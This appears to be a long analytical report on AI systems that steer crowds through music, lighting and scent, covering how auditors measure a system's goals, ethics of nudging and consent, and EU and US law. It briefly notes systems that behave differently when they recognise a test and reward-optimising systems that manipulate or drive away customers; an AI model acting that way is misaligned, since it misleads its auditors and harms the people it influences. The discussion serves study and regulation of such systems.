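The result depends on what the auditor includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model omits the real goal, whatever leads directly to that goal will look like the goal itself. An auditor who left out sales would conclude that the first system's goal was to make customers stay.

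### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Retraining shows whether a system adapts, while other methods score how closely its choices fit a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, suppose that the system pursues the goal with some level of skill, find the level that best predicts its choices, and compare those predictions with chance:

Score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the actual choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

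Suppose a shop has two playlists, and the one that leads to more sales changes from hour to hour. A system that chooses at random scores 0, one that picks the better playlist 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always picks it scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

Without knowing the system's exact goal, an auditor can use the method to test whether its choices fit any goal that depends on how long customers stay, including keeping them longer or moving them on. The auditor needs to be able to run different rules in the shop or a simulator, because a log of past behaviour alone is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues have tried the measure only in small simulated grid worlds.

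Both high and low scores can mislead. If lively music always sells better, an old CD player stuck on a lively album gets the maximum score. Retraining avoids this mistake, because the CD player would keep playing the same album after the auditor cut the link. A score of zero doesn't clear a system, because the auditor may have measured the wrong outcome. The score for sales is also zero whenever music doesn't affect sales, even if the system is programmed to maximise them.

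A system may also score badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure performance relative to capability:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a shop takes £2,000 a day with random playlists and £2,030 with the system choosing them, and would take £2,040 if the system made full use of its abilities. The system's goal-directedness is then 0.75, because it achieved £30 of a possible £40 gain. Everitt and colleagues tested language models from three companies on tasks such as building towers from blocks, and most models did not make full use of their abilities. An auditor would find this measure hard to apply to a shop mainly because the £2,040 would be hard to work out.

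Operators have begun to use language models, as the AI-run shop in San Francisco shows, and these are harder to audit than a table of sales estimates. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) had a language model find its way through a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that it was collecting keys. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's from its internal activity. They argue that auditors need evidence from both behaviour and internal activity.

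Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and many goals may fit about equally well. In a shop, the goals "sell more" and "sell more without annoying the regulars" might predict nearly the same playlists. They also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when several agents respond to each other, as the systems in neighbouring shops might.

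These are good reasons not to treat a score as proof of a system's true goals, but an auditor often doesn't need that proof. The retraining test can answer the narrower question of whether the system's choices change when music stops affecting customers, for the outcomes the auditor has chosen to include.

### Wrong simulators and misleading goals

A simulator that an auditor builds from logs may not match how people behave. If music raises real sales by 1% and the logs are too noisy to show it, the simulated customers may not respond to music. Retraining would then give the same results in both versions, and the auditor would wrongly clear the system.

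The auditor can partly solve this by making the simulated customers respond strongly to a playlist chosen at random. If training consistently moves the system towards that playlist, the system will use influence when it finds a way to. The simulator doesn't have to be realistic for this test, and the switch-off trial can measure the effect on real customers.

Realism matters more when auditors want to predict what a new system will do to people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. It did almost as well as a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change. But the people were simulated, and the researchers assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. Their method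 also works best with records from many different recommenders, and a shop that has used one system for years would not have those.

A system may also behave differently during a test than in normal use, either because its developer tuned it to pass or because it has learned to recognise tests.

Finally, a system can steer people even when its goal sounds harmless. If a shop rewards its system for average customer satisfaction, the system could raise the average by playing music that drives unhappy customers away, much as the town's system drove away teenagers. It could also raise satisfaction by gradually changing what customers like. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender would be successful by standard measures of engagement even if it completely replaced a user's preferences, as long as the user stayed engaged.

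Their remedy is to judge the system's choices by the preferences people would have had without it, or at least under random recommendations. A chain with a holdout could do something similar by asking customers of the neutral shops to rate the music the system has settled on elsewhere. The chain should also count how many customers have stopped coming, since the survey will miss them.

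## When is it acceptable to influence everyone in a place without asking them?

A shop can't play music only to the customers who agree to hear it. Even if 98% of people would accept a playlist, the chance that everyone in a group of 50 would accept it is 36%, and for 500 people in a station hall it is almost zero. If an operator needed everyone's consent, one person could decide the surroundings of all the others. Silence wouldn't solve the problem, because it is also imposed on everyone, and some people dislike it.

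### Is influence unavoidable?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that people who design surroundings inevitably influence others. Their standard example is a school cafeteria. Students tend to take food that comes early in the line or sits at eye level, so any arrangement affects what they eat. Thaler and Sunstein think the manager may as well put the healthy food where students are most likely to take it.

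Nobody can demand surroundings with no influence at all, but that doesn't entitle an operator to use any influence it likes. Similarly, a passenger on a crowded train who pushes others on purpose owes them an explanation, even though some bumping is unavoidable.

Optimisation also makes the effects of influence add up over time. Suppose half of all playlists raise a shop's sales by 2% and the other half lower them by 2%. If managers choose music by taste, a person who visits many shops will spend a little more in some and a little less in others, and the effects will roughly cancel out. If every shop instead uses a system that finds the playlist that raises its sales most, that person will spend more in all of them.

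Once an operator knows which playlist sells more, choosing the other one is just as deliberate, but the operator didn't have to find out. A shop must have some setting, but it doesn't have to measure customers' reactions, experiment on them and keep whatever sells. That closed loop therefore needs its own justification. The air-conditioning system that learned from shoppers' votes is easy to justify because it adjusted to what shoppers said they wanted, but a system that maximises takings can't be justified that way.

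### When does influence become manipulation?

Thaler and Sunstein's main safeguard is a publicity principle, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, under which an operator should not use a method it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They use this principle to reject subliminal advertising, even for good causes, because people cannot see it and so cannot monitor it.

Most shops could easily meet this standard. Music suppliers advertise that their playlists raise sales, and few shop owners would be embarrassed to admit hoping that they do. But an owner can be willing to defend the music in public without informing customers while they shop.

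In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) describes people who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay the same price for it a day later. When somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens concludes that they had acted on a rule they don't endorse, so the decision was not fully their own. He thinks techniques of this kind typically "work better in the dark".

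Bovens argues that a watchful person should be able, at least in principle, to recognise each instance of such techniques, and that a general announcement that a government uses them isn't enough. The cafeteria meets this condition, because anyone can see that the salad is at eye level and guess why. Music chosen by a closed-loop system in a shop doesn't meet it in practice, because a song sounds the same whether a shop assistant or a sales-maximising program chose it. A group of volunteers might need 100 hours of observation just to show that the music responds to the crowd.

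The nudges that Bovens discusses are also meant to benefit the person they influence or society. Some help people who forget to fill in a pension form, and others encourage donations to charity. A system that plays music to raise takings has neither purpose, so the usual arguments for nudges give it little support.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) argue that influence other than rational persuasion can reduce people's control over their own choices, because the choices then partly reflect the designer's tactics. They focus on how an influence works rather than whether people can see it. On this view, a sign saying "we play slow music to keep you here" would not make the music acceptable if the music still got around people's judgement.

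It is harder to say whether shop music does this. A customer who stays longer because the shop is pleasant is responding to a good reason, unlike one who loses track of time. Sales figures alone don't show which of these happened, so an operator who wanted to satisfy Hausman and Welch would also have to investigate why a setting worked.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Music that customers can hear still counts as hidden influence if they don't know its purpose. It meets the definition if it also exploits a weakness, such as a tendency to lose track of time, but probably doesn't if it works by making the shop more enjoyable.

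The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) uses the term "hypernudge" for systems that use large amounts of data to keep adjusting the choices people see, and she doubts that people can protect themselves by agreeing to a notice in advance. She is mostly concerned with personalised systems, but notices have the same problem with a shared system that learns, because a sign that accurately describes the settings in March may be wrong by June. The system's goal changes much less often, so an operator who can't predict which music it will play can still tell customers that it is meant to raise sales.

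Some philosophers worry more about one party being able to impose its will on others than about individual choices. Schmidt (2017) argues in *The Power to Nudge* that governments can avoid this "alien control" if their nudges are suitably transparent and under democratic control. A city that changes its street lighting could meet both conditions. Customers can't vote on a shop's music, so their main protection is the freedom to go elsewhere.

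### Can an operator wrong a group?

All of these accounts define manipulation by what happens to an individual, so they fit poorly when the effect on each person is tiny. If music raises sales by 1%, a customer who would have spent £20 spends another 20p, and probably gets something for it. No customer has much to complain about, but a chain of 1,000 shops that each take £2,000 a day gains £7.3 million a year in sales.

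The total alone doesn't prove that the chain has done anything wrong, because a good window display could raise just as much. The case that a group has been wronged, beyond any wrong to its individual members, is stronger when people lose something they could only have together. If a city plays irritating music near a demonstration and protesters leave half an hour early on average, the demonstration may no longer serve its purpose, and adding up the lost half-hours would miss most of that harm.

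An operator can also harm one part of a crowd while helping the rest, as happened when the town's calm music drove teenagers out of the square.

Data about a crowd can be enough to steer it, even without a profile of any person. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, describes how researchers in Eindhoven's Stratumseind used anonymised data to build profiles of the street's atmosphere and choose the colour and brightness of the lamps. The privacy researcher Maša Galič told Amnesty International that influencing a crowd with scent and colour still affects individuals, even if the city collects no personal data. Galič also objected that people had not had a proper chance to resist or organise. That objection is about the group as much as its members, because one visitor can't negotiate with a city about street lamps.

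### Rules for experiments on whole communities

Medical researchers have faced the consent problem for decades, because they sometimes have to test a measure on a whole hospital ward or town. In a cluster-randomised trial, they randomly assign such groups, rather than individuals, to different treatments. The 140-shop music trial had the same design. *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) sets out 15 recommendations for these trials in health research.

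Under one definition, being the direct target of an experimental change to their surroundings is enough to make someone a research participant, even if the researchers never speak to that person or record a name. By this standard, everyone who shops during a trial of background music is a participant, including customers in the comparison group.

Researchers normally need each participant's consent. An ethics committee can waive this requirement only if the trial would not be feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk, the sort people meet in daily life. Weijer and colleagues also warn researchers not to randomise whole groups merely to avoid asking individuals. The same warning could apply to a website that imposes one ranking on everybody and says individual consent is impossible, when it could easily let each user choose.

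Most trials of shop music should qualify for a waiver of consent, because nobody could ask every customer at the door of 140 shops and slow pop songs are a normal part of shopping. An auditor who switches a steering system off at random sites to measure its effect should also qualify. But the risk can be greater for a group than for any individual. Weijer and colleagues point out that researchers may underestimate risks to the group and find it hard to identify vulnerable people within it. For example, a committee that considered only the average visitor to the square would overlook the teenagers.

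The statement also limits what gatekeepers can do. A gatekeeper is someone who can speak for a group, such as a head teacher or a mayor. Gatekeepers with legitimate authority can allow researchers to include the group in a trial, but they can't consent on behalf of its members. Proxy consent is meant for people who can't decide for themselves, and the proxy needs to know their values well. A shopping-centre manager doesn't know the values of thousands of visitors, who can make their own decisions. If a trial could substantially affect a group, researchers should also consult its members, though they don't have to follow the members' advice.

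These rules need updating. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications that discussed the statement and found 24 gaps. Several matter for ambient influence, including when a trial counts as minimal risk, when researchers may enrol everyone who doesn't opt out, and what they owe to bystanders. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), a review of 160 trials, still described the statement's revision as forthcoming. Of the 135 trials that reported on patients' consent, 55 had not obtained it, and 13 of those gave no reason.

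One disagreement is about programmes that would go ahead anyway. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that there is little wrong with randomising the order in which sites receive a programme if all of them will get it but can't get it at once. Goldstein and colleagues report that Weijer and Monica Taljaard have replied to a similar argument that ethics review exists to protect participants, whoever controls the programme. A chain that is replacing its playlists everywhere could reasonably use the argument for randomising. The operator of a closed-loop system can't, because it has not decided on a setting in advance and is experimenting to find out what moves customers.

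### Companies and the definition of research

The Ottawa Statement covers research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. According to the Statement, projects meant only to improve a local service generally fall outside this definition and may not need review. A shop can therefore experiment with its music for years without asking anyone, although a university may need approval from an ethics committee to run the same experiment there for two weeks.

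Experiments by companies are not always worse than ordinary business decisions. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found in 16 studies that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own. If a shop may play either of two playlists without asking, it is hard to see why alternating them would wrong anyone, and the experiment may reveal that one of them drives some customers away. A loop of experiments that runs indefinitely raises a different concern, because its purpose is to keep increasing the operator's influence rather than to settle a question.

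### How four experiments handled consent

The best-known dispute over whether people consented to a change in their surroundings is about a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reduced the number of emotionally positive or negative posts in the feeds of randomly chosen users. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand (d = 0.02).

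The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the experiment, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

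The experiment would probably not have qualified for a waiver under the Ottawa standard. It changed personal feeds, so Facebook could have asked each user for consent in an on-screen message. The researchers may have feared that people who knew about the experiment would write differently. Weijer and colleagues recommend addressing that concern by changing what participants are told rather than by skipping consent. Facebook could have invited people to join a study of the news feed without saying which posts would change.

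The tiny average effect makes serious harm less likely, but it doesn't show how people who were already depressed reacted. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that, at Facebook's scale, even tiny effects could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Critics could use this point too, since it makes the combined effect on users harder to dismiss.

Moving Light has a better case for a waiver. Asking every festival visitor would have been impractical, and an arrow pointing left poses little risk. Corbetta and colleagues saw an advantage in not telling visitors about the sensors, because people who didn't know they were being watched could not react to it. The researchers stored nothing that could identify anyone. But they could have put up a sign just beyond the exit to explain the experiment after visitors had made their choice.

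The city spoke publicly about its tests of light and scent in Stratumseind. The project leader, Tinus Kanters, told the trade magazine Security Management that a central question was how to influence crowds, and described plans to spread a calming citrus scent with smoke machines. The city was willing to defend the project in public, so it would have passed Thaler and Sunstein's test. It did much worse by Bovens's standard, because the street had no information board when Amnesty International visited. Kanters agreed there should be one and said a design was ready.

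An online register showed where the sensors were and what they did, but not what happened to the information. Kanters said that hardly anyone had seemed interested, and that the bar owners had agreed quickly. Neither is good evidence that visitors consented. People can't object to a project they haven't heard of, and bar owners have their own reasons to want a busier, calmer street. The bar owners and the city could at most act as what the Ottawa Statement calls gatekeepers.

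Without a notice, people may also invent their own explanations. Cursor's *Atmospheric lighting for Stratumseind* describes how a man told Indre Kalinauskaite, a researcher observing the street's atmosphere, that he knew she was working undercover for the police. He then unzipped his jacket to show her he wasn't carrying anything illegal.

The Tokyo museum study of moving patterns took the most care. According to Mikawa and colleagues, the notice in front of the screens also explained what data the experiment would collect, and anyone who walked past it instead of taking the other route counted as having agreed. The ethics committee of NTT, the company that employed five of the six researchers, approved this procedure. None of the roughly 2,900 people who passed through asked to be excluded afterwards.

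Visitors who changed their minds could ask the staff to delete the data from when they walked through. Because the sensor didn't identify anyone, this would have meant also deleting the data of everyone else there at the time. Deletion also couldn't undo the influence the crowd experiment had already had on them.

### Can notice stand in for consent?

Weijer and colleagues encourage researchers to use posters and leaflets as a sign of respect when a committee has waived consent, but they don't accept these as a substitute for consent. But some of the writers whom Goldstein and colleagues reviewed think it may be enough to inform people and let them withdraw if a trial compares treatments that are already standard.

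This more flexible view is reasonable for the museum because visitors saw the notice before they reached the screens, had another route close by, and were there for pleasure. A commuter who reads a similar notice in a station has a train to catch. If every route to the platform has the same lighting, we can't judge whether the commuter agrees to it by whether they walk past the notice.

Even a well-placed notice fails if people don't understand it. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) reviewed experiments that told people about a nudge, usually a default (an option that applies unless a person changes it). In several, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had been told. In one pair of studies, about a third of people noticed without help that an option had been preselected, and a message pointing it out raised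 the share only to almost 60%. A shopper walking past a sign would probably pay less attention than these participants, who were sitting at a task that asked them to make a choice.

### Does influence still work when people know about it?

Bovens's suspicion that nudges work better when people are unaware of them has found little support. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with one option preselected. The preselection influenced their answers even when the researchers told them about it. Bruns and colleagues (2018) preselected a contribution to climate protection in a laboratory experiment with real money. Telling participants that the preselection might influence them, explaining its purpose, or doing both did not significantly change how much they gave.

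Michaelsen found the same pattern in most of the other experiments. Disclosure weakened the nudge in only one of the experiments on defaults with real consequences, where the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. In some other experiments, at least one version of the disclosure message made people more likely to go along with the nudge.

The experiments most relevant to shops are those that changed where healthy food was placed, because everyone who came in saw the same arrangement. Two field studies of this kind found that disclosure made no significant difference. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test with music or scent.

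These results are less reassuring than they look, because many participants didn't take in the disclosure. Suppose that noticing a default makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept it. A message that raises the share who notice from a third to 60% would then reduce acceptance by only about 5 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. The message can also increase acceptance directly, because an explanation that a default helps the climate is partly an argument for accepting it.

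People may also resist a nudge more when it doesn't serve a good cause. In an experiment on choosing features for an apartment, disclosing the nudge reduced choices of luxury features but not of environmentally friendly ones. In another experiment, disclosure weakened a nudge towards a riskier lottery. The charity experiment doesn't fit this pattern, and these are only a few studies. But encouraging people to spend more is closer to promoting luxury features than to promoting climate donations, so operators shouldn't assume that a sign reading "this music is here to make you spend more" would have no effect.

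If disclosure makes no difference to behaviour, operators have no good reason to keep the influence secret. But a sign disclosing it would also give customers little protection. They could complain, organise or shop elsewhere, though those who stayed would be influenced about as much as before.

### What the public accepts

Surveys generally find that people prefer influence they can see. Michaelsen cites a survey in which people were more willing to support informing employees about a medical plan than enrolling them in it by default.

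Yet many people accept unconscious influence for a cause they like. Reisch and Sunstein (2016) asked people in six European countries whether cinemas should have to show subliminal messages against smoking and overeating. Roughly a quarter of Danes approved, compared with about half of Britons and Italians. Support would probably be lower if the messages advertised popcorn. Even majority approval wouldn't settle whether the messages are acceptable, because the people who approve can't consent for those who don't.

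The timing of disclosure seems to matter for trust. In the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed, telling people about a nudge in advance had little effect on their opinion of whoever designed it. In two experiments where people found out afterwards, their opinion got worse. A sign beyond the exit, which Moving Light could have used, is better than no sign, but the operator may lose some goodwill that an earlier sign would have kept.

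### Where the positions agree and where they split

The table applies four of the positions to a shop whose system chooses music to raise sales. None of these writers discussed this case, so the verdicts are drawn from each position's general argument.

| What the shop tells customers | Thaler and Sunstein | Bovens | Susser and colleagues | Hausman and Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acceptable if the owner would defend it in public | Unacceptable | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness | Depends on how the music works |
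| A general statement on its website | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness and few customers would find out | Depends on how the music works |
| A clear sign at the door that states the goal | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Not manipulative if customers understand the sign | Depends on how the music works |

None of the four positions requires everyone's consent, and keeping the goal secret doesn't help an operator's case under any of them. A clear sign at the door would satisfy three of them. Hausman and Welch would still object if the music bypassed customers' judgement, and the operator would have to find out whether it did.

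The positions also differ on who has to benefit. Thaler and Sunstein designed nudges to help the people they influence, but a shop could pass their publicity test while helping only itself. Weijer and colleagues would require a research trial's benefits and harms to be in line with competent practice in its field. For a learning system in a shop, that would mean checking whether particular customers are worse off, not just whether sales have risen.

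The hardest cases are places that people can't avoid. Thaler and Sunstein count something as a nudge only if people can avoid it easily and cheaply, and a commuter can't easily avoid the lighting on the only platform. A sign would make the lighting less hidden but no more voluntary. Schmidt's answer is democratic control, which a city can provide for its streets and a public railway could provide for its stations. A private operator with no competitors nearby can offer people neither a vote nor an easy alternative, so it has the weakest case for steering them towards its own goals.

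## What limits apply now, and what further limits would work?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a law against ambient influence. It has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. It protects groups as well as individuals, and a system can break it without addressing anyone. But it applies only when a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a small rise in shop sales falls well short of significant harm.

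### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban covers selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it, so it can reach both the supplier of a music system and the shop that runs it. An authority has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique materially distorts how a person or a group behaves, or has that as its objective.
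3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to them or to other people, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains each element and recommends a narrow reading because the fines are the highest in the Act. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes.

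The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Software that learns from sales which playlist to choose probably qualifies, but a timetable does not, even if a manager drew it up after an experiment.

The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Under that description, audible music might count if customers don't realise that it makes them buy more. But most of the guidelines' examples are stimuli too brief, quiet or well hidden to notice, so a court could easily decide that audible music is not subliminal.

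The category of purposefully manipulative techniques fits ambient influence better. One of the European Commission's examples is "sensory manipulation", in which a system uses background sound or images to change people's mood, such as by making them anxious. The category includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so a sign at the door would not automatically make a system lawful. It also includes techniques that a system learns without any human intending it. This matters for closed-loop steering because the system may find a setting that works without anyone having chosen it. A provider is less likely to break the law if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

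Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A website counter that shows invented sales would be an example.

An authority can prove the second element by showing either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The objective may belong to the seller, the operator or the system itself, so the reward in the code could serve as evidence. But wanting to raise sales is not the same as wanting to distort behaviour, and the Act accepts advertising as a legitimate practice. If the authority relies on the effect, it only has to show that distortion is likely, using existing science and what is known about the system's impact. For music and scent, that science would help the operator more than the authority.

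When a system affects a group, the authority considers the group's average member. This could miss a system that barely affects most people but badly affects a few, such as the music that drove teenagers out of the town square. The guidelines therefore let authorities look at particular people or vulnerable groups instead. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

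According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Hardly any customers know how the system might affect them. But their ability to make an informed decision has to be substantially impaired, and it may not be if they can still read a price label without knowing why the shop feels pleasant.

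Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission suggests considering how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it builds up over time. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant.

### A supermarket and a station

In the first of two invented cases, a supermarket's system learns which music makes shoppers spend the most and raises spending by 1%. In the second, a station's system is meant to prevent dangerous crowding. Its reward is the number of people who leave a full platform, and it learns that harsh noise makes them leave fastest.

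| Element | Supermarket | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguable, because customers hear the music but don't know its purpose | Likely, because it resembles the guidelines' example of sound that causes anxiety |
| Distorted behaviour | A small change spread over many people | A large change in where people go |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful | Likely if people hurry away without knowing why |
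| Significant harm | No, unless a few households account for most of the increase | Depends on how likely injuries are |

If its spending rose by 1%, a household that normally spends £100 a week at the supermarket would spend £52 more a year, perhaps by buying an extra £2 item every other week, and would get groceries for the money. Across a million households the increase comes to £52 million, and the guidelines do count the number of people affected. But they also require effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so the supermarket would probably escape the ban even if its own records proved the 1% increase.

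The answer could change if the increase were uneven. Suppose 98 households in 100 don't respond to the music and the other two spend 50% more, mostly on alcohol. The average rise is still 1%, but each of those two households spends an extra £2,600 a year. Total takings would not reveal them, so an authority could find them only by following each household's purchases, for example through loyalty cards.

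At the station, the authority could prove the effect on movement within days by switching the noise on and off and counting people. Harm is harder to prove. Suppose the station normally has seven serious falls a year and the noise increases that number by half. The authority would need about 11 years of accident records with the noise and 11 years without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

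The ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely", so a regulator would not have to wait for an injury. It could argue that someone will probably get hurt, based on how fast people move and how densely they pack the stairs. The operator's good intentions would not be a defence if it could have foreseen the injuries and did nothing to prevent them. If the system instead learned to guide people calmly to the empty end of the platform, no significant harm would be likely and the ban would not apply.

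### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the changes delayed many duties for high-risk systems and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also kept the eight existing bans and added two. The new bans, which cover sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the Commission's 2025 guidelines as still current.

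A company that breaks any of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. But as of early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a decision against a company under Article 5(1)(a).

Enforcement of the Act as a whole has barely begun. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted in February 2026 that there had been no enforcement actions. By September, Denmark's digital agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the rules.

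McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was also recruiting 38 more people. The office's list of systemic risks includes "harmful manipulation", along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Regulators are unlikely to start with shop music when they have those other risks to address.

### Other laws that could apply

EU consumer law is a more promising route for the supermarket case. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to physical shops as well as websites and doesn't require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Authorities don't have to prove that anybody's behaviour changed. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average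 consumer's decisions.

A supermarket would reply that shops have always chosen music to sell more. Nobody knows whether a court would treat the practice differently because a program runs the experiments. The directive would be little use at the station, where passengers aren't deciding what to buy.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. This ban could apply to a marketplace that displays false counts, but not to a shop or a retailer's website that sells only its own goods. The largest platforms must also offer at least one way of ranking content that doesn't use a profile of the user. That option protects people from targeted influence, but the platform can still decide what everyone sees first.

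The same law gives approved researchers studying systemic risks access to internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure has operated since October 2025. Researchers could use it to obtain a platform's records of its ranking experiments, which they cannot get through test accounts. They have no equivalent right to data from shops, stations or streets.

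The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, businesses must tell people when they use one, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A shop that chose its music by reading customers' faces would have to put up a notice and avoid analysing its staff, but neither duty would apply if it used only a door counter and its tills.

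EU law also bans subliminal techniques in advertising on television and video services. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission declared in 1974 that subliminal broadcasting is contrary to the public interest. Both rules apply to broadcasts, so neither covers a shop's loudspeakers.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation online. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not be binding for some time. Its focus on online services suggests it would do little about physical places.

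The nearest American rule is the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980 the commission has accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so this test would fit the supermarket case better than the EU's threshold does. The commission would still have to show that buying an extra £2 item is an injury.

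State laws are narrower. Texas forbids AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime. New York requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, so the rule doesn't cover prices that are the same for everyone.

### Restricting what a system may do

Most of these laws require an authority to show how a system affects people, which is the hardest thing to prove about ambient influence. Lawmakers could instead restrict the system itself, as American law does with television adverts. It forbids adverts that are louder than the programmes around them, and a broadcaster breaks the rule even if the extra volume doesn't increase sales.

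The most direct restriction would forbid certain goals, such as raising spending or keeping people in a place longer, while allowing comfort, safety and energy saving. This restriction would make the sales-maximising loop illegal. In the earlier example of 1,000 shops with a 1% effect, the chain would lose £7.3 million a year in sales. Society would lose much less, because customers would save the money or spend it somewhere else.

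An operator could evade the ban by giving a forbidden goal a harmless name, for example by rewarding the system for "enjoyment" and measuring enjoyment by how long people stay. A rule limiting what data the system receives would be harder to evade. A system that receives only temperatures and customers' votes can't learn which playlist sells most, and an inspector can check a list of inputs without working out what the operator meant. A manager could still check sales every Monday and change the playlist by hand. That would restore a slow version of the loop, but a person would make the decision and answer for it.

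Lawmakers could also limit which settings a system may change, how far and how fast. Many American states already require digital billboards to show each image for several seconds. Limits on volume and brightness would prevent the harsh noise at the station, and a ban on stimuli that people can't perceive would prevent hidden messages. These rules would burden honest operators very little, but they would not stop a shop from choosing the playlist that gets customers to buy the most.

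A limit on how often a system may change its settings would mainly restrain small operators. With one change a week, a single shop would need more than four years to try the 240 combinations of music, light, scent and displays in the earlier example. A chain of 1,000 shops could try them all in a week by using different ones in different branches. The weekly limit would stop the chain from reacting to crowds hour by hour, but to slow its learning, lawmakers would also have to limit how much branches may differ.

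### Making operators show what they are doing

A public register would list each system's operator, goal, inputs and settings. Amsterdam has required organisations to report sensors in public spaces to a register since 2021, so the idea is practical. Eindhoven's register for Stratumseind listed sensors, but visitors also needed to know what the city was trying to change.

With registration, outsiders could catch an unregistered system without measuring its effect. If volunteers showed that a shop's music changes with the number of customers and the shop was not on the register, the authority would have a reason to inspect it. Registration wouldn't stop anyone from steering a crowd, however. The main burdens on operators would be paperwork and the loss of some trade secrets. They would be tempted to write that their system "improves the customer experience", so the form should ask for the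 exact quantity that the system tries to raise or lower.

A notice at the entrance would reach people who never look at a register and let them complain or go elsewhere, although it would probably change behaviour very little. Fixed wording would prevent vague notices. But if every shop had to display a notice for any automated control, people would soon ignore them, as many Californians ignore the chemical warnings on buildings and products. Notices should therefore be compulsory only for systems used to increase sales or compliance, not for thermostats.

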